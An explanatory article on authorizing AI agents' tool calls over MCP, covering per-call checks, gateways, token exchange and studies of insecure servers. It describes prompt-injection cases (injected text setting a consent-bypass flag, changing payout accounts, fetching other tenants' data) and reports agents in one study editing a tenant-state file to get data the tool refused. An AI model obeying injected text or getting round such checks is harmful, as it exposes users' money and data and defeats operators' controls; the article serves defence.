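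They applied the analyser to 6,137 servers, 2,421 in Python and 3,716 in JavaScript or TypeScript, and found insecure authorization in 2,846, or 46.4%. Adding up their results by category gives the following breakdown:

| What the analyser found | Servers |
|---|---|
| Correct authorization on each call | 2,554 |
| No check before or during the call | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result stored and reused | 242 |
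| A check while running that relies on memory shared between calls, or that covers only some cases | 1,639 |

The three insecure rows add up to more than 2,846 because one server can have tools with different faults. In the largest group, the developers did write a check, so the main problem isn't forgetting authorization altogether. Only 23 of the 66 servers in the breakdown with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were secure, a lower share than among the least-starred servers, though 66 is a small group.

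### How solid is the 46.4%?

The paper classifies only 5,400 of the 6,137 servers as secure or insecure and doesn't explain why it leaves out the other 737. Of the classified servers, 52.7% are insecure, so the headline percentage may be too low if the unclassified servers resemble them.

The analyser's own errors may push the other way. Huang and colleagues checked it by hand on 100 randomly chosen projects, half in each language group:

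| Task | Missed, Python | Missed, JavaScript/TypeScript | False positives, Python | False positives, JavaScript/TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the tools | 5.92% | 0.00% | 7.40% | 8.04% |
| Detecting authorization | 7.70% | 9.90% | 4.20% | 4.80% |
| Detecting what a tool can affect | 6.00% | 4.00% | 9.00% | 8.00% |

These rates are respectable for individual tools, but they are a poor guide to the error in the share of servers marked insecure. The 100 projects had 630 tools, about six each, and the overlap in the breakdown suggests that one insecure tool was enough to mark a whole server as insecure. If "missed" in the middle row means that the analyser overlooked a real check, a 9% chance of doing so on each of six tools would wrongly flag about 43% of the servers that protect every tool (1 − 0.91⁶). The true effect is likely to be much smaller, because that calculation treats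 the errors as independent, and they probably aren't when tools in one project tend to share the same checking code.

Some servers counted as insecure may not need a check. The paper's list of sensitive operations includes network requests, so a server that fetches public web pages for anyone who asks may count as insecure even though its operator has nothing to protect. More than half of the web scraping and search servers in the breakdown fell into the insecure group, and some of their developers may have intended open access.

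Some of the faults that Huang and colleagues examined by hand are serious. One server passed a caller's arguments to a system command without checking who the caller was. Others let any caller control the browser, mouse and keyboard of the machine they ran on. Another group of servers logged in to Slack or Amazon's cloud once, with a powerful credential, and then used that credential for every call, which made them confused deputies like Hardy's compiler.

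A smaller review better shows how often such faults matter in well-known software. Huang and colleagues looked at 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars each and found that 8 had authentication problems that let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. That is about 9%, far below 46.4%, but it counts only the worst outcome. Two of the eight projects already had public identifiers for similar flaws, one had released a fix, and disclosure was still under way for the other five. One of those five was arranging an identifier and had a fix that both sides had tested. Huang and colleagues chose to notify the maintainers of the thousands of other servers in stages because they couldn't report everything at once.

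Their remedy is to tie each authorization to a caller and a session. In their sample code, the server creates a session when a client connects, and every later call must belong to a session. New servers can't copy this directly, because the July 2026 revision removed both the opening handshake and sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). They have to identify the caller from the token on each request. For anything a server must remember between calls, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends storing it under the user's identity, which the server takes from the verified token and never from anything the client supplies. That way, the third caller, whose token names somebody else, can't use an authorization stored for Ben.

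### Servers on one person's machine

Many MCP servers run only on their user's computer. The harness starts the server as a local program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. MCP calls this arrangement stdio, and it involves no network address. Model Context Protocol advises these servers to take credentials from their environment instead of using its token scheme, so the lack of a token check is consistent with the standard.

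If Ana runs such a server on her laptop with her own credentials, storing her authorization does little harm. Only the client that started the server can send it calls, and that client runs on her behalf. Malicious software running under her account could usually read the same credentials directly, so it wouldn't need the server. The remote attacker in Huang and colleagues' study cannot reach a plain stdio server.

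It is unknown how many of the 2,846 are in this position, because the live tests ran local and web servers through the same proxy and the results don't separate them. About two thirds of the servers studied were developer tools, and many of those probably run only on the developer's own machine. The 46.4% is therefore good evidence of how people write MCP servers, but weak evidence of how many an outsider could attack today.

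Running a server locally isn't enough to protect it, though. If it listens on a web port of Ana's laptop, other programs there may be able to reach it, and sometimes a web page in her browser can too. The Model Context Protocol therefore recommends stdio for local servers, or else a token or a restricted channel between programs. Local servers also tend to become shared. If a colleague finds the tool useful and somebody puts it on the team's network, everyone who can connect can use the authorization stored for Ana. mcp-server-kubernetes supported both local and shared use, and its documentation covered setups with many clients.

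On one person's machine, even the faulty Kubernetes settings did much of what the user wanted. A user who turned on read-only mode wanted to keep the model from deleting something by accident, and a model that never sees the delete tool is unlikely to call it. The filter didn't have to stop the user, who could turn the mode off at any time. But operators of shared servers were using it to restrict other people, and it failed to do that.

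### Why hide tools anyway

Hiding tools that a caller can't use is still worthwhile once the server checks every call, because each tool in the list takes up space in the model's context. The space saved hardly matters for the shop's three tools, but it can be substantial on a server with several hundred.

A shorter list also prevents pointless attempts. If `change_payout_account` is listed, the model may try it for Ana, get a refusal, and take several more steps looking for another way. If the tool isn't listed, the model is more likely to tell her straight away that it can't help. A call to the hidden tool under Ana's name is worth investigating, like a $150 refund that her app should have stopped.

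Large projects use a short list of tools alongside stricter controls. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, GitHub's setup for automated agent workflows runs its MCP server in read-only mode and sends changes through a separate job with its own permissions. A gateway limits which tools the agent sees. An agent that learned the name of a hidden tool would still have to get past the read-only mode and the separate job.

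A tool list filtered by caller must be cached carefully. Under the July 2026 revision, each list comes with settings for how long a client may keep it and whether shared systems between client and server may store it. The specification's example allows five minutes and public storage. With those values, Ben's client could keep showing `change_payout_account` for five minutes after he stopped being a manager, and an intermediary might send his list to Ana. The shop should mark a list that depends on the caller as private. If it forgets but the call handler checks permissions itself, the result is a confusing list and some refused calls.

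Hiding a tool can also make the agent less helpful. The agent can't tell Ana that Ben can change the payout account if nothing in its context mentions the tool, so the shop may want to add a sentence about it to the prompt.

A list of tools can't separate a permitted use of a tool from a forbidden one. Ana needs `issue_refund` for the $40 refund, so it has to be on her list, and the request for $5,000 uses the same tool name. The tool's schema could set 100 as the maximum amount, but that limit works only if the client enforces it or the server checks each incoming amount against it.

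## What must the check at the execution endpoint decide?

Refunds of $40 and $5,000 both go through `issue_refund` and differ only in the amount, so permission to use the tool isn't enough to decide whether either call may run. Mellafe Zuvic calls control over which tools an agent has "capability gating" and contrasts it with per-call authorization, which takes the argument values into account. A token's permissions often apply to a whole tool too. As Surapani and colleagues point out, an OAuth permission such as `email.send` doesn't limit who receives the email. Checking a call against the tool's schema catches an amount sent as a word, but it accepts a stranger's account number because the number has the same valid format as the shop's own.

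The same distinction applies to a person's approval. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, asked users to approve shell commands but stored each answer under the tool's name alone, according to OSV's *GHSA-ffp3-3562-8cv3* (2026). Approving one harmless command in effect approved later ones too. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) ties an approval to a digest of the complete call, a short fingerprint that changes if any argument changes. With that design, Ben's approval of $150 on order 1042 couldn't be used for $1,500.

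### The decision as a function

A developer can write the decision as a function of five inputs:

```
decide(caller, tool, arguments, target, context) -> allow or deny
```

The caller is Ana, whom the server identifies from her verified token. The tool is `issue_refund`, and the arguments are an order number and an amount. The target is the order as the shop's database records it, including which shop it belongs to, what the customer paid and any earlier refunds. The context is whatever else the rule depends on, such as the time, previous calls or an approval from Ben.

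Published versions divide the inputs differently. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) uses the call, a "passport" with the agent's identity and limits, and a set of rules. *Agentao* (2026) uses the tool, its arguments, the state of the running program and the policy. Neither formula lists the target separately, although a developer could put it in the context or the state. Surapani and colleagues list it separately, and the third of Ana's requests below shows why that is useful.

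Suppose the company running Ana's server hosts several shops on it, and her token names her shop. Order 2077 belongs to a different shop.

| Ana's request | May she use `issue_refund`? | Is the amount within her $100 limit? | Does the order belong to her shop? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 on order 1042 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| $800 on order 1042 | Yes | No | Yes | Deny |
| $80 on order 2077 | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |

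A check on the tool alone would allow all three. Checking the amount as well would catch the $800 refund but not the refund on order 2077, because the server has to look up the order to find out who owns it. The order record also lets the server catch mistakes that Ana's limit would miss, such as an $80 refund on an order that cost $50.

Both *Agentao* and *Before the Tool Call* allow a third answer, which sends the call to a person. The shop could use this to ask Ben about the $800 refund.

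The context matters because Ana can split a large refund into small ones. Ten refunds of $80 each pass a limit of $100 per call. To stop this, the rule needs a running total. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives an example that forbids a transfer if it would bring the total within five minutes to 3,000, so a third transfer of 1,000 fails. But the total covers only one session, and AWS warns that a caller can reset a similar limit by starting a new session, because the caller supplies the session's identifier. The shop should instead add up refunds under Ana's verified identity.

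*Before the Tool Call* also requires that the same inputs always produce the same decision, with no model involved. AWS similarly advises that the check should be deterministic and shouldn't depend on how the agent arrived at the call. The decision can still change from one hour to the next if the context changes.

### What three agent frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents with a framework, which supplies the code that reads the model's tool calls and runs the tools. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited specific versions of the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain (with its companion library LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. Mellafe Zuvic looked for a deterministic check that examines the argument values after the model writes a call and before the tool runs, and that denies the call if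 anything fails.

All three frameworks limit which tools exist, but none checks by default whether the argument values are authorized.

LangChain looks up the tool's name in a table, usually validates the form of the arguments, and runs the tool. LangGraph does a similar lookup. Developers can attach callbacks to observe the process, but a callback's return value doesn't reliably stop a call. They can also add a component that pauses for human approval, but it isn't included by default.

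LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists, then passes the model's arguments to it. If the name is unknown, the framework returns a "not found" message to the model and doesn't treat the attempt as a security event.

The Stripe toolkit has two useful limits, a list of permitted actions and a restricted key, but within them it forwards whatever amount, currency, customer and payment the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic didn't examine the internals of Stripe's remote MCP server, which may have further checks.

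Mellafe Zuvic doesn't describe these findings as vulnerabilities, and that seems right. A general-purpose library can't come with Ana's $100 limit built in, so somebody at the shop has to write the rule. But a framework could block a tool that moves money until the developer attaches a rule to it. Three frameworks are a small sample, and Mellafe Zuvic chose them while proposing a control to fill the gap. Still, MCP leaves the same work to developers. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* notes that the protocol has no built-in point where a policy runs before a call.

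Some frameworks at least provide a place for the check. Google's Agent Development Kit, which the audit didn't cover, lets a developer attach a function that runs before each tool call and can block it. In the sample code in Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, this function compares a user ID in the tool call's arguments with the one stored for the session and returns an error if they differ. The developer still has to write the function and attach it.

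### ScopeGate, stage by stage

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed control, ScopeGate, is a function that runs between the model and the tools. It takes the proposed call, a context that the application trusts, and a policy that the operator wrote. In simplified Python, the algorithm looks like this:

```python
def decide(call, context, policy):
    try:
        if call.name not in policy.tools:
            return deny("scope")
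        rule = policy.tools[call.name]

        for name, allowed in rule.allowed_args.items():
            if call.args[name] not in allowed:
                return deny("authorization")

        if rule.money:
            amount = call.args[rule.amount_field]
            if not (is_finite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= rule.ceiling):
                return deny("money")

        if (rule.side_effecting and rule.needs_idempotency
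                and not context.idempotency_key):
            return deny("idempotency")

        return allow()
    except Exception:
        return deny("error")
```

The function denies any tool name that the policy doesn't list, including misspelled names and the names of tools that somebody added to the server without writing a rule.

**Allowed values.** For some arguments, the policy lists every acceptable value. This suits `change_payout_account`, because the shop has only one or two bank accounts. The check rejects any other account number, even if the model has read a convincing reason to use it.

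**Money ceiling.** The amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling. The code tests whether the amount is inside that range, which is safer than testing whether it is too large. Programs use the value NaN ("not a number") for results such as zero divided by zero, and every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A rule that denies when `amount > 100` would therefore let NaN through. Mellafe Zuvic's own bypass tests found this flaw in an early version of ScopeGate.

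**Idempotency.** An idempotency key is a unique label for one intended operation, which lets the receiving system recognise a repeat. If the connection drops after an agent requests a $40 refund and the agent retries with the same key, the payment provider can issue only one refund. ScopeGate denies a call that lacks a required key, but its algorithm checks only that a key is present. Another part of the system has to record which keys it has received, and the application has to reuse the key when it retries.

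The check denies by default, so a call runs only if it passes every stage. If the checking code fails along the way, for example because an argument is missing, the check also denies the call.

Mellafe Zuvic built two LangChain tools, one for refunds and one for changing a payout account, on top of a simulated merchant system. A fixed output stood in for a compromised model and specified an account that the merchant had not approved. LangChain's normal code ran the tool and changed the account. ScopeGate rejected the same call at the allowed-values stage, so the tool never ran. A companion test showed the same gap in LlamaIndex's default behaviour.

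A fixed output can't show how often a real model would propose such a call. In a separate simulation of a payment agent, GLM-4.5-air and GPT-4o-mini each proposed an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate denied every one.

The shop would need to add two things to this algorithm. The rules depend on the tool's name and don't mention the caller, so the server would have to load Ana's policy or Ben's according to the verified token. And a list of allowed values doesn't suit order numbers, because it would go out of date with the next sale. The refund function needs a lookup instead:

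```python
order = orders.find(call.args["order_id"])
if order is None or order.shop_id != caller.shop_id:
    return deny("target")
```

This code returns the same refusal whether an order doesn't exist or belongs to another shop, so a caller can't learn from it which order numbers exist.

### Facts that the model must not supply

The comparison above is only as reliable as `caller.shop_id`. If the server took that value from the call's arguments, a model that had read a hostile message could supply the other shop's number along with the order, and the check would pass.

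Mellafe Zuvic makes the same point about the policy. Injected text can change the account number in a proposed call, but it can't change the list of approved accounts if the model can't edit that list. If the model could edit it, one injection could corrupt both the call and the list. Mellafe Zuvic therefore rules out any policy content that comes from a model, even indirectly or in an early draft.

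*ToolFence* (2026) takes a less strict position. It uses a separate model call to turn the user's request into a policy before the agent reads any outside material. That model receives only the request and the tool descriptions, so text planted in an order can't influence it. It could still misinterpret the request and produce the wrong policy. The bigger problem for the shop is that a policy derived from Ana's request can't restrain Ana. The shop has to set her $100 limit, and a *ToolFence*-style policy could then narrow her permissions further for a particular task.

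One of Mellafe Zuvic's conditions, that the policy stay unchanged for the whole conversation, is too strict for this case. It prevents an attacker from altering the policy partway through, but like a stored approval, a frozen policy would still apply in Ana's open conversations after she left the support team. It would be safer to let the shop change the policy at any time through a channel that the agent can't reach.

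#### Three parameters that should not have been in the schema

Strands Agents is an open-source toolkit from AWS for building agents, and a companion package supplies ready-made tools. Between July 31 and August 6, 2026, AWS published three advisories about tools in that package. In each case, the model could set a parameter that a security control depended on.

- **A consent flag.** The shell tool asked a person to approve each command before running it. Its schema also included a parameter for running without interaction, which switched the approval step off. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), injected text could lead the model to set this parameter, and commands would then run without approval. Version 0.8.0 fixed the flaw.
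- **A proxy.** Operators could attach a credential to the web request tool and list the hosts that were allowed to receive it. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) explains that the model could also choose the proxy, an intermediate server that the request passes through. The destination passed the check, but the credential could reach an attacker's proxy in readable form. AWS fixed this in version 0.8.2 and advised operators who had configured such credentials to replace them, even without signs of exposure.
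- **A tenant namespace.** A tenant is one of several customers who share a system. Three memory tools kept tenants apart only by a namespace, a label on each stored record, and the model could set the label. AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) reports that a logged-in user could read, change or delete another tenant's memories, or plant false ones. Version 0.8.3 fixed the flaw.

AWS classifies the namespace flaw as an insecure direct object reference, meaning the software uses an identifier from the caller without checking the caller's right to the object it identifies. Refunding order 2077 for Ana would be the same mistake.

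Forkast traces these three flaws and a fourth from July 15 to a single design error: exposing security-sensitive parameters to the model. The error is easy to make because a developer may give a function a convenient option for automated use, and the framework then turns every parameter of the function into a field that the model can fill in. AWS later disclosed another consent bypass, *CVE-2026-78379*, in which the flag reached a tool through a second tool that runs other tools.

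The proxy flaw also shows that checking the right argument may not be enough if another argument can change the effect of the call. ScopeGate's algorithm denies tools that the policy doesn't list, but it ignores any argument that the rule doesn't mention, so a rule that checked only the hostname would also have let the proxy through. The stricter monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* rejects every argument that the tool's registration doesn't allow. The server should do the same, even for fields that the published schema leaves out, because a caller with their own program can send any field.

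#### Sorting the parameters

*ToolFence* sorts a tool's parameters into three groups. The application fixes some before the agent runs and derives others from a specific field in the result of an earlier lookup. The model may choose the rest, as long as they carry no authority. For a refund, the shop comes from Ana's token, the order number comes from an order the agent has already read, and the model can write the apology to the customer.

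AWS's temporal policies can enforce the middle kind. In one AWS example, an agent may transfer money only to an account that a lookup returned within the past hour of the same session. This blocks transfers to an account number the model invented. The ownership check is still needed, because if `read_order` returned other shops' orders, the policy would allow refunds on them too.

Frameworks now make this separation fairly easy. Google's kit separates the arguments, which the model sets, from a "tool context" that the developer sets. LangChain leaves the parameter carrying developer-set information out of the schema it sends to the model, and lets developers put user IDs in a context that can't change during a run. An earlier LangChain guide, *How to pass run time values to tools*, warned that letting the model control a user ID could be a security risk.

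#### Is it enough to validate the tenant?

Many services let the caller name a tenant and then check that the caller has access to it. This works for Ana, because the server would refuse any shop except the one her token covers, but it works less well for an accountant who serves three shops.

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested this with a hotel system. The agent's credential covered three hotels, and its task concerned one of them. The tool took a hotel ID as an argument and correctly checked it against the credential. In 41 trials, the user's message gave an ordinary business reason for fetching figures for another of the three hotels. The models called the tool for those figures in 26 trials, and it returned them every time.

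Those 26 results are weaker evidence than they look, because the user had a right to both hotels' data and made the request in their own message. A manager who really wanted a comparison would be glad of the answer. Other trials in the same study are more worrying, because the instruction came from somebody with no rights at all. Baig and colleagues hid it in a guest's note, and in 9 of 18 trials Gemini 3.1 Pro fetched the other hotel's data, which let that person choose among the hotels that the credential covered. The seven other models never fetched that data in their combined 48 trials.

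Baig and colleagues recommend removing the tenant from the tool's arguments and having the server take it from a signed credential. A user with several tenants picks one in a separate step, and the server validates the choice. With the argument removed, the tool accepted no call for another hotel in 56 trials that used the business reason. In 12 of them, however, the agent got the data anyway by tampering with the test system's record of which hotel it was working for, which was an ordinary file the agent could edit. An agent can't alter a signed token without invalidating the signature.

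A developer can remove the tenant from the arguments, but not the order number, because the server needs it to identify the order Ana means. For any identifier that has to stay in the call, the server needs to look up the record and check its ownership.

### When a rule is missing

DeepTutor is an open-source application in which an administrator can grant each user a set of MCP tools. Before version 1.4.10, a user whose grant didn't mention MCP tools could use every one the administrator had set up, including tools for files, the shell and the browser. NVD's *CVE-2026-58168 Detail* (2026) traces the flaw to a function that returned `None`, Python's value for "no value", instead of a denial. The rest of the program treated `None` as meaning the user had no restrictions.

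The error looks roughly like this in simplified code:

```python
# Fails open: no entry in the grant means no limit
allowed = grant.get("mcp_tools")
may_call = allowed is None or tool in allowed

# Fails closed: no entry in the grant means no tools
allowed = grant.get("mcp_tools") or []
may_call = tool in allowed
```

VulnCheck's *DeepTutor &lt; 1.4.10* describes the flaw as an insecure default and rates its severity at 7.7 out of 10. An attacker needed only an ordinary account, and text injected into an ordinary user's session could have the same effect. OSV's *CVE-2026-58168* (2026) lists affected versions back to 0.2.0.

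The first version of that code is understandable. In many programs, an absent setting means "use the normal behaviour", and on a single-user installation the normal behaviour is probably to allow everything. That meaning has to change when the program gets a second user, and it is easy to miss a place in the code that needs the change.

Google's sample code for a database tool shows how a small difference in code can determine whether a missing policy list blocks a query or disables the check. The list names the tables that the tool may read. If it is missing, the Python version treats it as empty and refuses any query that touches a table. The Go version runs the check only if it finds a list of the expected type, so it skips the check when the list is missing. Google presents both versions as placeholders, but developers do copy sample code.

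The check must also decide what to do when it can't identify the caller. *Before the Tool Call* requires it to deny the call if the agent's passport is invalid, expired or suspended, or if the policy is unavailable. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* describes an authorization add-on for Strands that denies every tool if it can't identify the user.

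Failing closed can lock out legitimate users. Baig and colleagues' production system reads each user's tenants from group names in a signed token, and it refuses the whole token if any grant is malformed. They chose this because quietly skipping a bad grant looks like an ordinary malfunction and takes longer to diagnose. But an administrator could add a user to the wrong level of the group tree with a single misclick, and the refusal then locked a legitimate user out of every tenant. Baig and colleagues therefore made an exception for group names that aren't written as grants, which the system now skips and records.

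They also found that their parser accepted digits from other writing systems. Python converts these to the same numbers, so group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same tenant. The parser now accepts only the digits 0 to 9, without leading zeros.

### Roles, attributes and relationships

Developers usually write authorization rules in one of three styles. Role-based rules attach permissions to a job, so that support staff may use `issue_refund` and managers may also use `change_payout_account`. Attribute-based rules compare properties of the caller, action, object and circumstances, such as an amount and a limit. Relationship-based rules follow connections between people and things, such as those from Ana to her shop and from the shop to its orders. Ana's three requests need some rules of each style.

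AWS's gateway uses a policy language called Cedar. A rule for Ana's refunds could look like this, with the gateway's address shortened and amounts in whole dollars:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
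  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 100
};
```

The first part names the kind of caller, the tool and the gateway. The conditions check a role from Ana's token and an amount from the call, so the rule combines a role with an attribute. Cedar denies every request that no `permit` rule matches. A matching `forbid` rule overrides any matching `permit` rule, so the shop could add one to suspend all refunds during an investigation without editing the other rules.

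Small errors in such a rule can block valid calls or allow invalid ones. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has a similar example, in which the text limits refunds to "$500 or less" but the rule requires an amount below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. The rule also has no lower bound, so a negative amount would satisfy it.

The rule for Ana allows the $80 refund on order 1042 and denies the $800 one, but it also allows the $80 refund on order 2077, which belongs to another shop. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a gateway policy can use the caller's identity and the tool's input, but it can't define its own object types. The input identifies the order only by its number, 2077, so the rule can't check who owns it.

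A relationship-based authorization service such as OpenFGA can answer that question. It stores facts like which users belong to a group and which roles a group has, and uses them to determine who may call a tool. A grant can also expire, so Ben could let Ana change the payout account for one afternoon. OpenFGA's guide for MCP servers describes using these facts to filter the tool list, and advises checking access again when the tool runs.

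For the refund on order 2077, the shop's operator would also store which shop employs each person and which shop owns each order. A rule would let a person refund an order if they work for the shop that owns it. The service would find no connection between Ana and order 2077, so it would deny the call. This approach is useful when access depends on a chain of relationships, as when a regional manager oversees a group of shops. But the operator has to keep the stored facts up to date, adding an entry for every sale. If the orders database already records the shop, the lookup in the refund function makes the same check with less to maintain.

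## Where should the check be placed?

Where the check is placed determines what data it can look up, which calls reach it, and who can turn it off. For example, the shop's database records which shop owns order 2077, so a check that can't look up the order can't refuse Ana's refund on it.

Developers usually choose among four places for the check. Harness middleware is code in the harness that runs before each tool call, like the function that Google's kit lets developers attach. A gateway, or proxy, is a separate program between the clients and one or more servers. The dispatcher is the part of a server that receives `tools/call`, looks up the tool's name and runs the matching function. The backend service holds the data or produces the effect. At the shop, this could be a refund service that contacts the payment provider when the MCP server calls it.

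| Placement | What the check can use | Calls that never reach it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness middleware | The signed-in user, the arguments and the conversation; ownership only if it can query the database | Calls from any other client or script | Whoever runs the harness, and an agent that can edit the harness's files |
| Gateway | The caller's token, the tool and its arguments, for every server behind it; usually not ownership | Calls sent straight to a server, and tools that run inside the harness | The gateway's administrators |
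| Server's dispatcher | The token, the arguments and any record the server can look up | Requests from other programs that use the same backend, such as a website | The server's developers and operators |
| Backend service | The record itself, including its owner; the user only if the server passes the identity on | Direct changes to the database, and payments made elsewhere with the same key | The backend's operators |

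Only the harness has the whole conversation, so middleware in the harness can stop a $95 refund that Ana never asked for, as an approval dialog can. A gateway would receive that refund as a valid request with her token.

A gateway is most useful in front of software that an organization can't change. For example, a gateway rule against delete tools would have protected the Kubernetes server with the faulty read-only mode, at least from clients that connected through the gateway.

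Gateways differ in what they can do to a request, depending on their design. Baran (2026), in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy*, compares two products connected to a policy engine from Cerbos, which published the article. One, agentgateway, can only forward or refuse a tool call. The other, LiteLLM, also handles the application's requests to the model, so it can remove forbidden tools from a request before the model receives it. Baran recommends logging each removal because the application gets a normal response and may not know that a tool is missing.

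Gateways also have to read the arguments. Baran notes that agentgateway holds only a limited portion of each request's body for the check, so a rule can't use anything beyond that limit. Under MCP's July 2026 revision, a server can have clients copy chosen arguments into the request's headers, which are easier for a gateway to read. The server must reject a request whose header and body disagree, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A gateway that decides from the header alone relies on the server to do this, because a caller could otherwise put a permitted region in the header and a forbidden one in the body.

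A check in the dispatcher covers every tool on the server, including tools that a developer adds later. A check in the refund service also covers refunds that come from the shop's website or a nightly job.

### Making the check unavoidable

A gateway can't protect the shop's server if Ana's laptop can also reach the server directly. To make calls that skip the check fail, the shop has to give the credential needed to perform the action only to the enforcement point, and the backend has to refuse every caller without that credential.

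For refunds, the shop could set this up as follows:

1. It stores the payment provider's key in the refund service and removes every other copy.
2. The refund service accepts requests only from the MCP server, which identifies itself with its own credential.
3. If the shop relies on a gateway for any rule, the MCP server accepts calls only from that gateway.

The harness and the model's context never contain the payment key, so injected text can't get the model to reveal it. If someone has ever copied the key into a script or a settings file, the shop should replace it, because anyone with the copy can issue refunds without any check.

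Amazon's gateway can support this arrangement. It runs under an execution role, an identity with its own permissions. AWS says this role can be used to invoke tools and read stored secrets. If only that role may invoke the refund function, the agent can't call it directly. The shop still has to withhold the permission from the agent's own role, because adding a gateway doesn't remove access the agent already has.

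Keeping credentials in a gateway also concentrates risk. A gateway that holds keys for twenty services is a more valuable target than any one of those services, and a flaw in it could expose all twenty. The shop can limit the damage by letting the gateway call each service but keeping the more powerful keys, such as the payment key, inside the services.

### Whose identity reaches the backend?

The refund service can be a confused deputy even when the key is isolated. If the MCP server uses a shared service credential, it identifies itself the same way whether it acts for Ana, Ben or the third caller. The refund service can confirm that the request came from the server, but it can't apply Ana's limit. It could accept a user name in the request, but then it would rely on the server to supply the right one.

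The alternative is a credential that carries the user's identity, but the server can't just forward the token it received from Ana's client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* forbids this and requires a separate token for any further service the server calls. If services accepted one another's tokens, any of them could use a token it received to act as Ana on another service.

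OAuth has a procedure called token exchange for this situation. The MCP server validates Ana's token, presents it to the authorization server and asks for a new one to use with the refund service. The new token could contain these fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "refund-service",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": 1796468405
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the user, and `act` identifies the agent acting for her. The `aud` field, short for audience, identifies the only service that should accept the token, and `exp` is the token's expiry time. The authorization server signs the token, so nobody can change Ana's name to Ben's without invalidating the signature. The refund service can then apply Ana's limit and log that an agent made the request on her behalf.

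The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, recommends tokens of this kind. It advises narrowing the permissions at each step and forbids expanding them beyond those of the person who delegated them. In its example of an agent that pays invoices, the payment service itself checks the agent's role, the amount and whether the supplier is approved, and requires further approval for larger payments.

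These tokens can be very short-lived. The gateway in Security Boulevard's *Your MCP Server Is a Resource Server Now. Act Like It* (2026) exchanges the caller's token for one that is valid for five seconds and only for one type of operation on one service. This makes a stolen token much less useful. But the token doesn't limit the amount of a refund, and a program could send many requests in five seconds unless the service accepts each token only once.

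A service also can't determine from a user's identity what the user wants done. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes how users of GitHub's MCP server gave it blanket access to their accounts, far more than the task required. Malicious or compromised tools could then use the users' own credentials to read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones.

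Delegation is harder when a request leaves the company. Olivier (2026), in *MCP authorization standards*, considers delegation between organisations unsolved, although businesses can handle some cases by contract. An MCP extension called Enterprise Managed Authorization aims to solve part of the problem, building on a draft OAuth method for passing on proof of a user's identity. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026) includes the extension in a test between clients and other companies' servers.

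The refund service is the last place that has both Ana's identity and the order, so it is the best place for rules that depend on both. The payment provider has no record of the shop's staff, so it couldn't apply her limit even if the request included her name.

### What MCP requires and leaves open

The authorization rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification of July 28, 2026 work at the transport level. They cover the web request that carries a tool call, but don't define what the tool may do. They are also optional, because the specification says that servers using web transports "SHOULD" follow them, which in standards language is a strong recommendation.

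In systems that adopt the scheme, the client must name the intended MCP server whenever it asks for a token. The server must reject tokens issued for any other service and must not pass on the tokens it receives. These rules can help prevent clients from bypassing a gateway. If the gateway and the shop's server have separate audiences, the shop's server must reject a token that Ana obtained for the gateway. This keeps her from bypassing the gateway only if the authorization server also refuses to issue her a token for the shop's server.

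Under the rules, the developer decides what each scope means. A scope is a named permission in a token, such as `refunds:create`. If a token lacks a scope that a call needs, the server should return a 403 error that names the scope, and the client can then request a new token. The server may choose the required scope based on the call's arguments, so the shop could require `refunds:large` for amounts over $100 and have the authorization server grant it only to managers.

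That would stop Ana's $800 refund, but once Ben has the scope, his token permits every large refund until it expires, including refunds on another shop's orders. Olivier, who co-founded Cerbos, points out that the authorization server sets a token's scopes before the call is made, so the scopes can't depend on the call's arguments. The MCP server can check the arguments itself, but MCP doesn't define that check.

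The NSA reported in May that many MCP implementations had no authentication, and that those with it often didn't enforce roles. The July revision still keeps authorization optional and leaves roles to the developer.

### Two working gateways

MCP allows a gateway to add the missing check. Uppala's proxy is a simple example. Every tool has one or more tags, such as "payments" or "analytics". The agent's signed token contains its role, and a policy file lists the tags that each role may use. When the agent asks for the tool list, the proxy returns only tools with a permitted tag. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the role and tags again before passing the call on, so a call to a hidden tool fails even if the model invents the name or finds it in injected text.

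Uppala measured how long the proxy took to answer 1,000 discovery requests on one machine. The median was 1.523 milliseconds, and 99% of requests took 4.426 milliseconds or less. The database query accounted for 1.385 milliseconds of the median and the permission check for 0.002. Uppala estimates that a model usually takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice the delay.

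The timings don't cover tool calls, heavy traffic or a policy service elsewhere on a network. The rules are also simpler than the shop's. Uppala doesn't describe any check of argument values, so the proxy would treat refunds of $40 and $5,000 the same way. Looking up an order's owner would add at least one more query, but the delay would probably still be small compared with the model's.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway does check arguments, using Cedar rules like the one for Ana's refunds. Its policy feature became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). If the policy engine that applies these rules allows a call, the gateway invokes the tool under its execution role.

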